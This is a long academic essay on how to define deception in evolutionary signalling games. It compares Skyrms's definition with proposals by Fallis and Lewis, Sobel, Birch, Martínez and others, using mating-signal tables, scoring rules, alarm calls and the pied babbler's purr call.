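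The Brier rule has another problem. Suppose the performer in the shell game uses the first cup less often than the others, so that the probabilities are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the ball happens to be under the first cup. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, and the probabilities become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The truth is now nearly twice as likely as it was, yet the Brier inaccuracy rises from 1.102 to 1.125. If ruling out a false state can never mislead, then the Brier rule is the wrong measure of misleadingness. The logarithmic rule doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the probability of the true state, which always rises when a signal eliminates a false state and leaves the ratios between the others unchanged.

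Fallis and Lewis have argued elsewhere, from principles about elimination and related cases, that the Brier rule is not a good measure of accuracy. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls their conclusions somewhat hasty. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* replies that Fallis and Lewis overlook that some false hypotheses may be closer to the truth than others, and recommends scoring rules that take this into account. This is a fair point about states that have a natural order, but it is less clear how it helps with the cups, where one wrong cup seems as wrong as another. For signalling games, the logarithmic rule looks like the safer choice for now, although adopting it means accepting that the terrestrial female in the 65-to-35 mixture doesn't mislead the male.

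### Misled compared with what?

Both rules, as Fallis and Lewis use them, compare the posterior with the prior. The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, makes a different comparison. He asks what the receiver would have believed if the sender had sent something else. It would be too broad, he thinks, to call a message deceptive whenever it leaves the receiver short of certainty about the truth, and too narrow to require that the receiver rule the truth out altogether. On his definition, a message is deceptive in a given state if there is an alternative message, one that would have left the true state possible in the receiver's eyes, such that

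beliefs after the message sent = p × beliefs after the alternative + (1 − p) × beliefs that give the true state no probability,

for some p less than 1. In other words, the receiver ends up with the beliefs he would have had after the alternative, diluted with falsehood. Sobel proves that this is the same as saying that, when we go from the alternative to the message sent, the probability of the true state shrinks by at least as large a factor as that of any other state. The definition needs no scoring rule. If neither set of beliefs is a dilution of the other, it simply doesn't class the message as deceptive on the strength of that comparison.

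The two approaches agree on Fallis and Lewis's example. When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the male's posteriors are (7/9, 2/9, 0). Signal 2 would have given him (2/9, 7/9, 0). The posteriors after signal 1 are a mixture of those after signal 2, with weight 2/7, and certainty that she is terrestrial, with weight 5/7. So signal 1 is deceptive on Sobel's definition too.

The scoring rules and Sobel's definition disagree about withholding information. Suppose the street performer knows where the ball is and turns over one of the two empty cups at random. Your probabilities go from a third for each cup to a half for each of the remaining two, which is an improvement by any of the scoring rules. But he could have turned over the cup with the ball in it. Your new belief is an even mixture of the truth and certainty that the ball is under the wrong cup, so he has deceived you on Sobel's definition.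 Sobel accepts this kind of result, saying explicitly that partial disclosure improves on the prior but is still deceptive when full disclosure is possible. He also points out that omitting information may be deceptive under the guidelines of the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

Fallis and Lewis note that Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, Hauser, and Fallis himself in an earlier article hold a similar view, on which it is enough that the deceiver prevents someone from ending up epistemically better off. An attraction of this view is that it covers the firefly that copies another species' mating flashes, even though its signal stops misleading on the accuracy test once males have adjusted to the mimicry. But Fallis and Lewis side with the philosophers who call this keeping someone in the dark, or keeping him ignorant, and who reserve "deception" for making someone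 epistemically worse off. They allow that withholding information may be sneaky, and that in some cases it also misleads. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), Fallis had already used the distinction against Skyrms, arguing that Skyrms's signals leave the receiver less well off epistemically than she could have been, but don't mislead her.

Sobel defends his comparison with two objections to using the prior. First, a receiver might ignore the sender completely and still hold beliefs less accurate than the prior, in which case every message would count as deceptive although none had any effect. Second, every message available to a sender might count as deceptive. Sobel thinks any notion of deception must ensure that a sender can't deceive a receiver who ignores her, and that she can always avoid deceiving.

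These objections have force for the receiver's credences, which can be wrong in any way, but much less for posteriors. If the posteriors are the same after every signal, they equal the prior, and no signal makes anything less accurate. If we average the posterior probability of the true state over all the signals, weighting each by how often the sender sends it, we get that state's prior probability. So there is always some signal after which the true state is at least as likely as before, and on the logarithmic rule that signal doesn't mislead. On the Brier rule, every signal can mislead. Suppose the states have probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the sender has one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. In state 1, both signals mislead the receiver, even the one that truthfully rules out state 3.

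Sobel's better point is that silence can be informative. If a lookout usually calls when there is a hawk, her silence is evidence that there isn't one, so the flock's probabilities after silence are not the prior. Fallis and Lewis can still use the prior as a fixed point of reference, but they can't describe it as what the receiver would have believed without a signal.

On the other hand, whether a signal is deceptive on Sobel's definition depends on how the receiver would have responded to messages that nobody sends. In Skyrms's original equilibrium with only two signals, the amphibious female does not deceive the male, because her only alternative would have convinced him that she was aquatic. If we add a third signal that no female ever sends, but that the male would take as proof that the sender was amphibious, her usual signal becomes deceptive, even though it produces the same posteriors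 and the same response as before. She still has no reason to send the third signal, since he would respond by going to the water. For bacteria or fireflies, it is hard to see what would determine how a receiver would interpret a signal that has never occurred.

Sobel's definition does have an advantage with gullible receivers. It applies to whatever beliefs the receiver forms, so it covers the newcomer to the flock who takes every sharp call as proof of a hawk, provided that a soft call would have reassured him. But the comparison with the prior is better at separating withholding from misleading. You could reasonably complain that a performer misled you if he left you more confident in the wrong cup than you were before, but not if he showed you an empty one.

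### Errors that cost the receiver more

Martínez finds Fallis and Lewis's counterexamples to Skyrms convincing, but he objects that both definitions ignore payoffs. On either definition, whether a signal misleads depends only on which signals go with which states and how often. Martínez considers it reasonable to think that a distorted picture of the stakes matters more to the receiver than a distorted picture of the probabilities. He leaves the relation between accuracy and payoffs for another paper.

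In Skyrms's game, a signal can make the male's probabilities more accurate and still lower his payoff. With no signal, his best choice is the water, which gets him 10 if the female is amphibious. In that state, signal 1 in the original equilibrium makes his probabilities more accurate, and as a result he goes to the beach and gets 8. (Averaged over all three states, the signals still help him.) The misleading signal in the variant makes his probabilities less accurate and also sends him to the beach, where he again gets 8.

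Nobody seems to have replied to Martínez directly, but a reply could draw on the work of the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, who shows how to derive scoring rules from practical losses. He averages the values of the good and bad decisions that someone might make on the basis of a credence. Under some natural assumptions, the result is the sort of measure that epistemologists already accept. On this approach, scoring rules do take payoffs into account, but they average over many possible decisions, whereas the receiver in a signalling game faces only one.

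That suggests fitting the measure more closely to the receiver's situation, and Sobel proposes something like this. We could specify a class of preferences that the receiver might have, and count one set of beliefs as further from the truth than another if receivers with those preferences do worse when they act on it. Where the states have an order, this could make small errors count for less than large ones. If there are five hawks, a receiver who divides his probability equally between four and six seems closer to the truth than one who divides it equally between three and seven, but the logarithmic and Brier rules give both the same score.

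Fitting the measure to a single receiver's payoffs in a single game would be a mistake, though, because "misleading" would then mean much the same as "harmful". The amphibious female's vague but true signal would become misleading again, since in that state it lowers the male's payoff by 2 compared with no signal. We would also miss misleading signals that are harmless. If a lookout gives a false alarm to a flock that was about to fly off anyway, the birds lose nothing, but the alarm still makes a hawk seem more likely when there isn't one.

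## What the sender gains, and compared with what

On Skyrms's definition, a misleading signal deceives only if the sender benefits from it, and whether she benefits depends on what we compare her payoff with. The lookout who raises a false alarm and eats what the flock leaves behind gets a payoff of 2. That is more than the 1 she would get from a soft call or from a flock that knew the truth, and more than the 1.3 she averages when there is no hawk. In other games the comparisons give different answers, and Fallis and Lewis describe two games in which they think Skyrms's choice of comparison gives the wrong result.

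There are at least five things we could compare the sender's payoff with:

- **Full knowledge:** what she would get if the receiver knew the true state. This is Skyrms's full-information baseline.
- **Silence:** what she would get if the receiver had only the prior to go on.
- **The best other signal:** the most she could get in that state by sending something else, given how the receiver now responds.
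- **The average in that state:** what she gets there on average, weighting each signal by how often she sends it.
- **Another whole strategy:** what she would get, averaged over all the states, if she signalled differently and the receiver adjusted to it.

### A gain that selection works against

Fallis and Lewis's first game is a cut-down version of Skyrms's, with only terrestrial and amphibious females, in equal numbers. The payoffs, with the female's first, are these:

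| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females send signal 1 three times in four and signal 3 the rest of the time. Amphibious females send signals 1 and 2 three times in eight each, and signal 3 one time in four. The male responds as well as he can:

| | Probability that she is amphibious | Male's best response | Amphibious female gets |
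|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 1/3 | Land | 4 |
| Signal 2 | 1 | Water | 0 |
| Signal 3 | 1/2 | Beach | 12 |

An amphibious female who sends signal 1 misleads the male, because the signal lowers the probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3. She gets 4. If he had known what she was, he would have taken her to the water and she would have got 0. So she benefits by Skyrms's standard, and at the male's expense, since he gets 0 instead of 10.

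But she could have got 12 by sending signal 3, which doesn't mislead the male because both types send it equally often. She could also have got 12 by sending nothing, since a male who receives no signal chooses the beach. Her average in this state is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12, or 4.5. Signal 1 gives her less than that, so under the replicator dynamics amphibious females will send it less often.

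Whether the females benefit depends on which alternative strategy theirs is compared with. Their average payoff is 8.3. If each type had its own signal, they would average 6, but if they all sent the same signal they would always get 12. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the answer depends on the population's history. If the population used to reveal everything, it had a reason to adopt the present strategy, so its misleading signals could be deception. If it used to reveal nothing, adopting the strategy was a mistake. Skyrms's clause treats both cases the same way, so it fails to separate deception from accident, which was its purpose. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, replaces Skyrms's misinformation clause but keeps his test of benefit, and Fallis and Lewis point out that the same objection applies to McWhirter.

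The selection against signal 1 may not last, however. Suppose amphibious females send signal 3 more and more often, as the dynamics predict, while terrestrial females don't change. Once amphibious females send it more than three times in eight, it is good enough evidence of an amphibious female that the male's best response is the water. Signal 3 then gives her a payoff of 0, and signal 1, with a payoff of 4, is her best choice. Fallis and Lewis claim only that signal 1 has a below-average payoff under this strategy and others close to it, which is true. But the result of comparing its payoff with the average can change over time, even though signal 1 misleads the male throughout.

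### A signal that spreads without meeting the clause

In Fallis and Lewis's other game, all three types of female are equally common, and each does best when the male knows what she is:

| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Amphibious | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

With three signals, the females could all identify themselves and get a payoff of 10, but they have so far evolved only two. Terrestrial females send signal 1, and the others send signal 2. After signal 2, the male expects a payoff of 6 on the beach and 5 in the water, so he goes to the beach, where an amphibious female gets only 2. If she sends signal 1 instead, he takes her to land and she gets 5.

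Suppose amphibious females now send signal 1 two times in seven. After signal 1 the male's posteriors are (7/9, 2/9, 0), as in the misleading variant of Skyrms's game, but here land is still his best response. Her average payoff in this state is 2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 2, or about 2.9. Signal 1 gives her 5, which is above that average, so its use will spread.

Yet on Skyrms's clause she doesn't benefit, because she would have got 10 if the male had known the truth. Fallis and Lewis think that she plainly deceives him, even though she would rather he knew what she was. People sometimes lie because they have no way of getting the truth across. A patient with an unfamiliar illness might claim the symptoms of a familiar one because it is the only way to get any treatment. He would much prefer the doctor to understand what is wrong, but he still deceives her.

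The deception in this game is temporary, because selection leads amphibious females to send the misleading signal, signal 1, more often until it no longer misleads the male. Under the logarithmic rule, this happens once they send it half the time, because the probability of the true state is then back at 1/3. When they always send it, it means "terrestrial or amphibious" and is merely vague.

Skyrms's clause is therefore both too wide and too narrow. I think the trouble is that the sender often could not give the receiver full knowledge. Comparing her payoff with what she would get if the receiver had full knowledge shows whether she gains from the receiver's ignorance, which is a reasonable measure of how far their interests conflict. But selection and learning favour a signal when it does better than the other things senders are doing, and in this game a sender cannot use any of those alternatives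 to let the male know that she is amphibious.

### "No accident" as a replacement

Fallis and Lewis keep the idea that the sender must benefit, but they want the benefit to guarantee that it is no accident that she sends the misleading signal. They consider several ways to guarantee this. The signal might be part of an equilibrium, which would explain why it persists. It might give her a higher payoff than the alternatives in that state, or at least a higher payoff than the average. Or she might have adopted a whole strategy that includes the signal because that strategy gave her a higher payoff than her previous one. They admit they can't yet turn this list into necessary and sufficient conditions.

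Their example of deception at equilibrium is the variant of Skyrms's game in which terrestrial and amphibious females usually name their own type but sometimes name the other. The table compares it with the two games above. The first five rows give an amphibious female's payoffs, and the last three give averages over all the states.

| | Two-state game | Two-signal game | Variant of Skyrms's game |
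|---|---|---|---|
| The misleading signal | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Full knowledge | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Silence | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Best other signal | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Average in that state | 4.5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| The whole strategy | 8.3 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Revealing every state | 6 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Silence in every state | 12 | 4.7 | 4 |

In the variant, the male goes to the beach after either signal 1 or signal 2, so an amphibious female gets a payoff of 10 whichever she sends. She therefore gains nothing by sending signal 1, which misleads him, instead of signal 2, which informs him. Fallis and Lewis accept that the dynamics don't make signal 1 more common, but reply that the dynamics don't make it less common either. They argue that the strategies are in equilibrium and that the female's strategy gives her the maximum payoff of 10 in every state, so she does at least as well as she did under any earlier strategy.

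### Is it enough that the whole strategy pays?

The trouble with this argument is that the vague strategy, in which terrestrial and amphibious females always send the same signal, also gives a payoff of 10 in every state, and it doesn't mislead the male on the accuracy test. The females gain, compared with revealing everything, because the male doesn't find out which type he has met, and they can achieve that without misleading him.

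Fallis and Lewis anticipate the worry that the population might reach a particular equilibrium by accident. They answer that many of the equilibria involve misleading signals. If each type sends signal 1 between one-fifth and four-fifths of the time, and all such pairs of frequencies are equally likely, the signal misleads the male about amphibious females in about one case in nine. But even if it misled him in most cases, that would only make the outcome less surprising, and would not show that the females send the signal because it misleads.

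The strategy as a whole has a better defence. If amphibious females stopped sending signal 1 and terrestrial females carried on as before, signal 1 would come only from terrestrial females, and the male would respond to it by going to land. He would also become confident enough after signal 2 to go to the water. The amphibious females would then get 2 instead of 10. So their misleading signals help to keep the male uncertain, and they profit from his uncertainty. However, any one amphibious female gets 10 whether or not she sends the misleading signal herself, so selection among individuals doesn't reward her for sending it. The defence works better for a single sender who is in different states on different occasions and can learn which overall pattern of signalling benefits her.

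A whole strategy can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the misleading signal. Fallis and Lewis mention such a case in the two-state game. Terrestrial females send signal 1 four times in five and signal 2 otherwise, while amphibious females send each half the time. The male goes to land after signal 1 and to the water after signal 2. An amphibious female gets 4 by misleading him and 0 by sending signal 2, so signal 1 is her best choice. Yet females average 5.8 under this strategy, less than the 6 they would average by revealing everything. The shortfall comes from the terrestrial females who send signal 2 and get nothing because the male goes to the water.

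So we can't tell whether the sender benefits from misleading the receiver just from whether her strategy is profitable. It seems better to compare the misleading signal with the best signal she could have sent in that state without misleading him. In the two-signal game, the amphibious female gets 5 instead of 2, so she gains by misleading him. In the original two-state example she loses by it, and in the variant of Skyrms's game it makes no difference. The drawback of this comparison is that Fallis and Lewis's example of deception at equilibrium no longer counts as deception, at least for a female choosing between signals on a given occasion.

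Martínez has a different worry about judging signals one at a time. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, each trying to reduce a different kind of distortion. He argues that some perfectly cooperative ways of managing the channel count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition and other functional theories. Looking at the whole strategy can reveal this cooperation, but looking at the sender's payoff alone can't, because she may gain from either cooperation or exploitation.

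### Senders who gain nothing themselves

So far the sender has been the one who benefits. Artiga and Paternotte deny that this is necessary for deception. They imagine a species in which a mutation lets some animals detect an elusive predator. These animals warn the others with an existing call for a different predator. The others then flee in a way that isn't the best response to the predator that is actually there, but is better than anything else they would have done. The call also makes the caller easier to spot, but it could still evolve if it saved enough of the caller's relatives.

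Artiga and Paternotte's other example involves spite. Some red fire ants kill queens that lack a particular gene, at some harm to themselves. In the imagined case, ants instead mark such a queen with the chemical that normally identifies an intruder, so that other workers kill her. This harms the deceiver and also the workers she deceives, who lose a related queen. Artiga and Paternotte say that this deception, too, could evolve only through its effects on kin.

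Birch (2019) explains in *Altruistic Deception* that whether Fallis and Lewis's appeal to the sender's genes covers such cases depends on how we measure payoffs. If a payoff is classical fitness, meaning the animal's own survival and reproduction, the clause rules out the alarm caller by definition. Inclusive fitness also counts the animal's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Suppose that a call reduces the caller's offspring by 0.1 on average and increases the offspring of three full siblings by 0.1 each. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the weighted gain is 0.15, which is more than the caller's loss of 0.1.

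Birch warns that the calculation is harder in a signalling game. My sum assumed that the call adds a fixed amount to each sibling's success, but here the effect of a call depends on how the receiver responds. Crediting the sender with the right share without counting anything twice is then a technical problem. The reply from kinship is therefore sound in principle, but it makes the payoffs much harder to obtain for real animals.

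Birch thinks the benefit requirement is "too heavy-handed". He instead requires the sender to send the signal as part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can pass down the generations through genes or learning. Selection must also have maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs, no matter who receives them, from the receiver's response in that state. This excludes accidents directly, and it allows for the alarm caller without our having to decide whether she "really" benefits.

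Artiga and Paternotte reach a similar position by defining a deceptive trait as one whose function is to misinform. On the account they favour, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. They think biologists include benefit in the definition partly because it helps them find deception in the field and partly because it makes the evolution of deception easy to understand. These are good reasons to look for a benefit, but they don't make it part of what deception is. Their definition in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) also leaves out gains in fitness.

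In the variant of Skyrms's game, the functional test gives the same result as the comparison I suggested above. The females' strategy persists because the male goes to the beach, and he would also go there after the informative signal. I find it hard to see how misinforming him could be the function of signal 1 if senders who informed him would do equally well.

The argument from human behaviour is harder to answer by appealing to genes. Someone may risk his own reputation to spread a damaging rumour about a colleague. Artiga and Paternotte also cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which some people were willing to tell a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else considerably more. Self-deception creates a similar difficulty, since a man who convinces himself that his chest pains are indigestion may only harm himself. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* gives a single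 functional account of biological deception, human deception and self-deception.

A defender of the benefit clause could say that a person's payoff is whatever he wants, so the malicious gossip benefits when his colleague suffers. Economists often use "payoff" this way, and the clause would then cover almost every deliberate deceiver. But we would have to know what someone wanted in order to tell whether he benefited, and Skyrms introduced the clause so that we could identify deception without asking about anyone's intentions.

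## What the receiver loses, and receivers who gain

On Skyrms's definition, a deceptive signal benefits the sender "at the expense of the receiver". Hauser also requires that the receiver lose, but Searcy and Nowicki don't. In a note that Fallis and Lewis quote, Skyrms says that one could argue about whether to include this requirement, but that he doesn't think the choice matters much. Birch reports that Skyrms was willing to call the broader category "weak deception" and cases in which the receiver loses "strong deception".

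### Why require harm?

Birch explains the appeal of a harm clause using a definition by the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. They consider a signal that senders give in more than one circumstance and that always produces the same response. The response usually benefits receivers, but deception can occur if in another circumstance it benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Without the harm clause, the definition would cover many signals that have two uses and help both sender and receiver in each. The definition could instead require the signal to be false, but many animal signals have no content definite enough to be false. Harm is often easier to establish, because a flock that flees when there is no threat loses feeding time whatever the alarm call means.

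The clause therefore partly substitutes for a judgement about falsity, and it is less useful to anyone who has another way of picking out misleading signals. Birch finds it puzzling that Shea and colleagues require harm as well as false content. Fallis and Lewis, who test for accuracy, leave harm out. They point out that people often deceive others for their own good, for example to spare them embarrassment. More importantly, they argue that harm to the receiver does not help explain why the sender sends the signal. This seems right, since a lookout that raises false alarms to eat what the flock leaves behind would call just as often if the other birds were already full and lost nothing by leaving.

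With Skyrms's full-information baseline, the harm clause is almost redundant. Suppose that payoffs depend only on the state and the act, not on the signal, and that the sender gets more than she would if the receiver knew the true state. Then the receiver must be acting differently from how he would with full information. With full information he would choose the best act for himself in that state, so he must now be getting less, unless two acts tie for best. Apart from such ties, the sender's benefit implies the receiver's loss, so weak and strong deception coincide.

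This standard also implies that no receiver can gain from deception. A kind teacher may tell a student that her essay isn't the worst in the class even if it is. In the model, the truth could never leave the student worse off, because she would respond to it in the best possible way. But real students sometimes give up after bad news. To represent a white lie, the model needs either a different baseline or a receiver who would respond badly to the truth.

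### Harm compared with what?

The table gives the male's payoffs in Skyrms's game. The second row is for the equilibrium in which terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and the third is for the variant in which they usually signal their own type but sometimes signal the other.

| | Terrestrial | Amphibious | Purely aquatic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
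| Skyrms's equilibrium | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8.67 |
| Misleading variant | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8.67 |
| No signals | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

In Skyrms's equilibrium, the male's average payoff is 1.33 lower than it would be with full information and 2 higher than it would be with no signals, so whether the signals harm him depends on which of these cases is the baseline.

A receiver's average payoff can't show whether signalling harms him, because the answer depends largely on the baseline. His average is always highest with full information. If he plays his best response, he can't average less than he would with no signals, since he could always ignore them. So if the baseline is no signals, no signalling strategy could reduce such a receiver's average payoff and count as harming him.

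Compared with silence, the shared signal raises the male's payoff from 0 to 8 when the female is terrestrial but lowers it from 10 to 8 when she is amphibious.

However, neither baseline shows whether the male loses by being misled. By the accuracy test, the variant has one misleading signal and Skyrms's equilibrium has none, yet his payoffs are the same in both. He does worse than he would with full information because he doesn't know which type he has met, and the misleading signal does not increase that loss.

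To isolate the effect of misleading the male, we can again compare the signal with the best one that the sender could have used in that state without misleading him. In the variant, an amphibious female could have sent signal 2, and the male would still have gone to the beach and got 8. In the game where females have only two signals, an amphibious female who passes for terrestrial leaves the male with 0 on land. Her other signal would have given him 2 on the beach, so he loses 2 by being misled. A harm clause with this baseline would at least add something to the benefit clause.

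### Deception that helps the receiver

Birch wants a definition that allows for deception that benefits the receiver. He gives no weight to the intuition that white lies are deceptive, because "deception" in biology is a technical term, as "altruism" is. He argues instead that a definition should guide research. If biologists define deception as harmful, they won't look for cases that resemble ordinary deception except that the receiver gains. If they do find such a case, they will describe it in terms that hide the resemblance. Skyrms's distinction between weak and strong deception would avoid part of this problem, but his weak version still requires the sender to benefit.

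Birch's own definition replaces harm with exploitation. A signal S, sent in state X, is biologically deceptive if and only if:

1. Sending S in X produces some behaviour B in the receiver.
2. It does so not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits the receiver in some other state, X′, and S raises the probability of X′.
3. The sender sends S in X as part of a strategy.
4. Selection has maintained this strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from receivers' doing B in X.

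The word "because" in the second condition refers to history. The receiver responds as he does because the response paid off in X′ in the past, and selection or learning reinforced it. The response may also pay off in X, as long as this isn't why he makes it. The last two conditions replace a requirement that the sender benefit.

A false alarm meets these conditions if the caller's strategy persists because the flock flees. The birds flee because fleeing has saved them from hawks, and a hawk is more probable given the call. The shared signal in Skyrms's equilibrium doesn't meet the conditions, since the male responds to it by going to the beach because the beach suits both types of female. For the same reason, the definition excludes a cooperative sender who has too few signals and must use one for two states, provided that the response suits both states.

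In the misleading variant, a female who sends signal 1 is probably terrestrial, but the male goes to the beach instead of dry land because she might be amphibious. He responds this way partly because of the payoff with amphibious females, so an amphibious female who sends signal 1 seems not to be deceiving him on Birch's definition, but Fallis and Lewis regard her signal as a clear example of deception. The two definitions agree about the game with only two signals, where the male goes to land after signal 1 only because land pays off with terrestrial females.

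Birch objects that it is unclear how biologists could apply a scoring rule to animals in the field. But his second condition isn't easy to apply either, since it requires biologists to know why the receiver came to respond as it does.

### The babbler's purr

Birch's example is the southern pied babbler, a bird whose adults give a soft "purr call" when they feed their young. By the age of about 14 days, the nestlings associate the call with food. In the days after the young leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food, particularly in the minutes after an alarm call. The fledglings come towards them because purrs have meant food, and this takes them away from the predator. On Birch's account, the adults benefit the young by exploiting a response that the young learned in another kind of situation.

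There is good evidence that the purr attracts birds to food. In *Recruitment Calling*, Radford and Ridley (2006) studied 12 groups of wild babblers in the Kalahari. When an adult purred while foraging, another bird approached within 20 seconds in 82 of 108 cases. Recorded purrs attracted a bird in eight of ten trials, compared with two of ten for an ordinary contact call. Independent fledglings that responded to a natural purr had more success at the new patch than at their previous ones, while those that didn't respond showed no significant improvement.

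Raihani and Ridley (2007), in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*, found that young birds responded in the same way to recordings of purrs given with and without food, which suggests that they expected food each time. They could also respond this way if a purr simply meant "come here", in which case the adults wouldn't be misleading anyone. Two other findings favour the food interpretation. Birch notes that nestlings were more likely to beg at a purr when they hadn't recently eaten. The journalist Susan Milius describes a later experiment in which the researchers played extra purrs near nests. After two days, chicks that heard them at mealtimes begged at the sound more readily than was usual for their age, while chicks that heard them without food hardly responded. Both findings concern chicks in the nest, though, and a fledgling on the ground may have learned a more general meaning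 for the purr.

Raihani and Ridley write more cautiously that adults "seemed" to use the association with food to get fledglings to move, for example when leading them away from danger. They also report that fledglings benefited directly from approaching an adult that purred without food. This makes Birch's interpretation plausible, but the experiments on the food association didn't test the effect of purring after an alarm.

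Birch calls the behaviour cooperative deception and leaves open whether it is altruistic. In biology, an act is altruistic only if it reduces the actor's lifetime reproduction, and caring for one's own offspring doesn't normally count. The best candidates are therefore helpers that aren't the fledglings' parents. A purr might attract the predator to the caller, but nobody has shown that purring harms callers in this way. Milius reports that the adults that purred and fluttered most at the nest were the most likely to lose weight, but that was during feeding visits, not alarms. Radford and Ridley found that the breeding pair gave foraging purrs more often than the other adults did, in 6.6% of observation periods compared with 3.8%. If the same is true after alarms, many of the callers will be parents.

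Two of Birch's conditions are also in tension. The fourth requires selection to have maintained the adults' strategy because fledglings come when adults purr near a predator. But if coming has saved fledglings for many generations, selection has presumably favoured fledglings that come in that situation. The benefit would then help to explain their response, and the second condition would fail. Birch maintains that fledglings respond because each has learned to associate purrs with food. That may be true of each bird, but babblers might learn the association so readily partly because it has also protected them from predators. This is less of a problem for the example if the adults' strategy is recent, or if adults learn it rather than inherit it.

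Birch thinks the conditions for such deception are probably rare. The sender must know more than the receiver about both the state of the world and the best response to it. Past encounters with predators must have shaped the adult's behaviour but not the fledgling's, which is most likely when one party is experienced and the other is very young. Full information is a poor baseline for a fledgling because it can't yet respond to alarm calls as an adult does. Accurate information about the predator might therefore help it less than a false promise of food.

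### Sender and receiver as partners

Martínez raises a different problem for describing one player as gaining at another's expense. He argues that we shouldn't call a signal manipulative without looking at the whole arrangement it belongs to. He bases this on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about communication that loses some of the original message.

The sender encodes the state as a signal, and the receiver decodes the signal as an act. Together their strategies determine the probability of each act in each state. Martínez calls these probabilities a code, and he treats the code as what the players ultimately care about because it determines what each of them gets.

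Engineers measure how bad it is to decode one thing as another using a distortion measure. Martínez derives one from the payoffs:

distortion = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

A distortion of 0 means the best possible payoff, and 1 means the worst. The two players have different payoffs, so each has a separate distortion measure. In Skyrms's game, going to the beach with a terrestrial female has a distortion of 0 for her and 0.2 for the male.

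The rate of a code is the amount of information, in bits, that the act carries about the state. For any target average distortion, we can calculate the lowest rate that achieves it. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and both players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without communication they can't reduce the average distortion below 2/3, and eliminating it takes 1.58 bits. These figures depend only on the priors and payoffs, so they describe the problem the players face before either has chosen a strategy.

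In Skyrms's game, no code can eliminate distortion for both players. The best codes lie on a frontier, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Here are its two ends and its midpoint, with payoffs calculated from the distortions:

| | Female's distortion | Male's distortion | Female's average payoff | Male's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for sender | 0 | 0.133 | 10 | 8.67 |
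| Center | 0.267 | 0.067 | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Best for receiver | 0.533 | 0 | 4.67 | 10 |

"Best for sender" is Skyrms's equilibrium. In "Best for receiver", terrestrial females have their own signal and the other two types share one, so the male always knows whether to choose land or water. Both codes have a rate of 0.92 bits, and Martínez points out that no reachable point requires more. The male therefore loses in Skyrms's equilibrium because the signals separate aquatic females from the rest, when he would prefer them to separate terrestrial females from the rest, and not because he gets too little information.

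"Center" is halfway between the two ends for both players, and Martínez thinks a fully cooperative team might well choose it. One way to produce it is as follows:

- Terrestrial females send signal 1 with probability 0.3 and signal 3 with probability 0.7.
- Amphibious females send signal 2 with probability 0.7 and signal 3 with probability 0.3.
- Aquatic females always send signal 2.
- The male goes to land after signal 1, to the water after signal 2 and to the beach after signal 3.

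When an amphibious female sends signal 3, she misleads the male, both by Skyrms's standard and on the accuracy test. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get with full information, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. So the signal is deceptive on Skyrms's definition, although it belongs to a code that strikes an even balance between the players. (Martínez counts signal 2 as deceptive too, but it leaves both players with exactly their full-information payoffs, so it fails the benefit clause.)

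Martínez finds it awkward to say that the female is manipulating the male in such a fair arrangement. He adds that receivers also have power, since they can withhold acts the sender wants. If the female manipulates the male in her best equilibrium, then the male manipulates the female in his, by never going to the beach.

### Does fairness excuse the signal?

Martínez objects to the language of conflict and manipulation that goes with Skyrms's definition of deception, but says he doesn't contest the definition itself. The distinction matters because a fair code can contain a deceptive signal, just as a fair business partnership can include an occasional lie.

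Martínez himself notes another simple way to produce exactly the same code. Each type of female sends her own signal, so the male always knows her type. He then chooses at random, going to the beach seven times in ten with terrestrial females and three times in ten with amphibious ones. Each type of female is as likely as before to end up in each place, and the payoffs are the same, but no signal misleads him. In the first version he sometimes goes to the beach because he is wrong about the female's type, whereas here he sometimes goes there knowing her type, although he would do better elsewhere. A definition of deception should distinguish these situations, but the code is the same in both.

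Zack Davis's *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* describes another compromise, in which the female sometimes reveals whether she is terrestrial or amphibious and sometimes sends a vague signal that covers both. If she does each half the time, and aquatic females have their own signal, the players average 7.33 and 9.33, as they do in "Center". No signal misleads the male on the accuracy test, though the vague one is still deceptive on Skyrms's original definition. Martínez's argument is therefore more of a problem for Skyrms than for those who use the accuracy test, because the test allows a fair compromise of this kind with no deceptive signals.

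A female also has no clear reason to keep to the "Center" strategy. Given the male's responses to the three signals, any terrestrial or amphibious female would do better by always sending signal 3. Martínez acknowledges that only the two ends of the frontier are equilibria. A cooperative team could design "Center", but we wouldn't expect natural selection acting on each player separately to maintain it.

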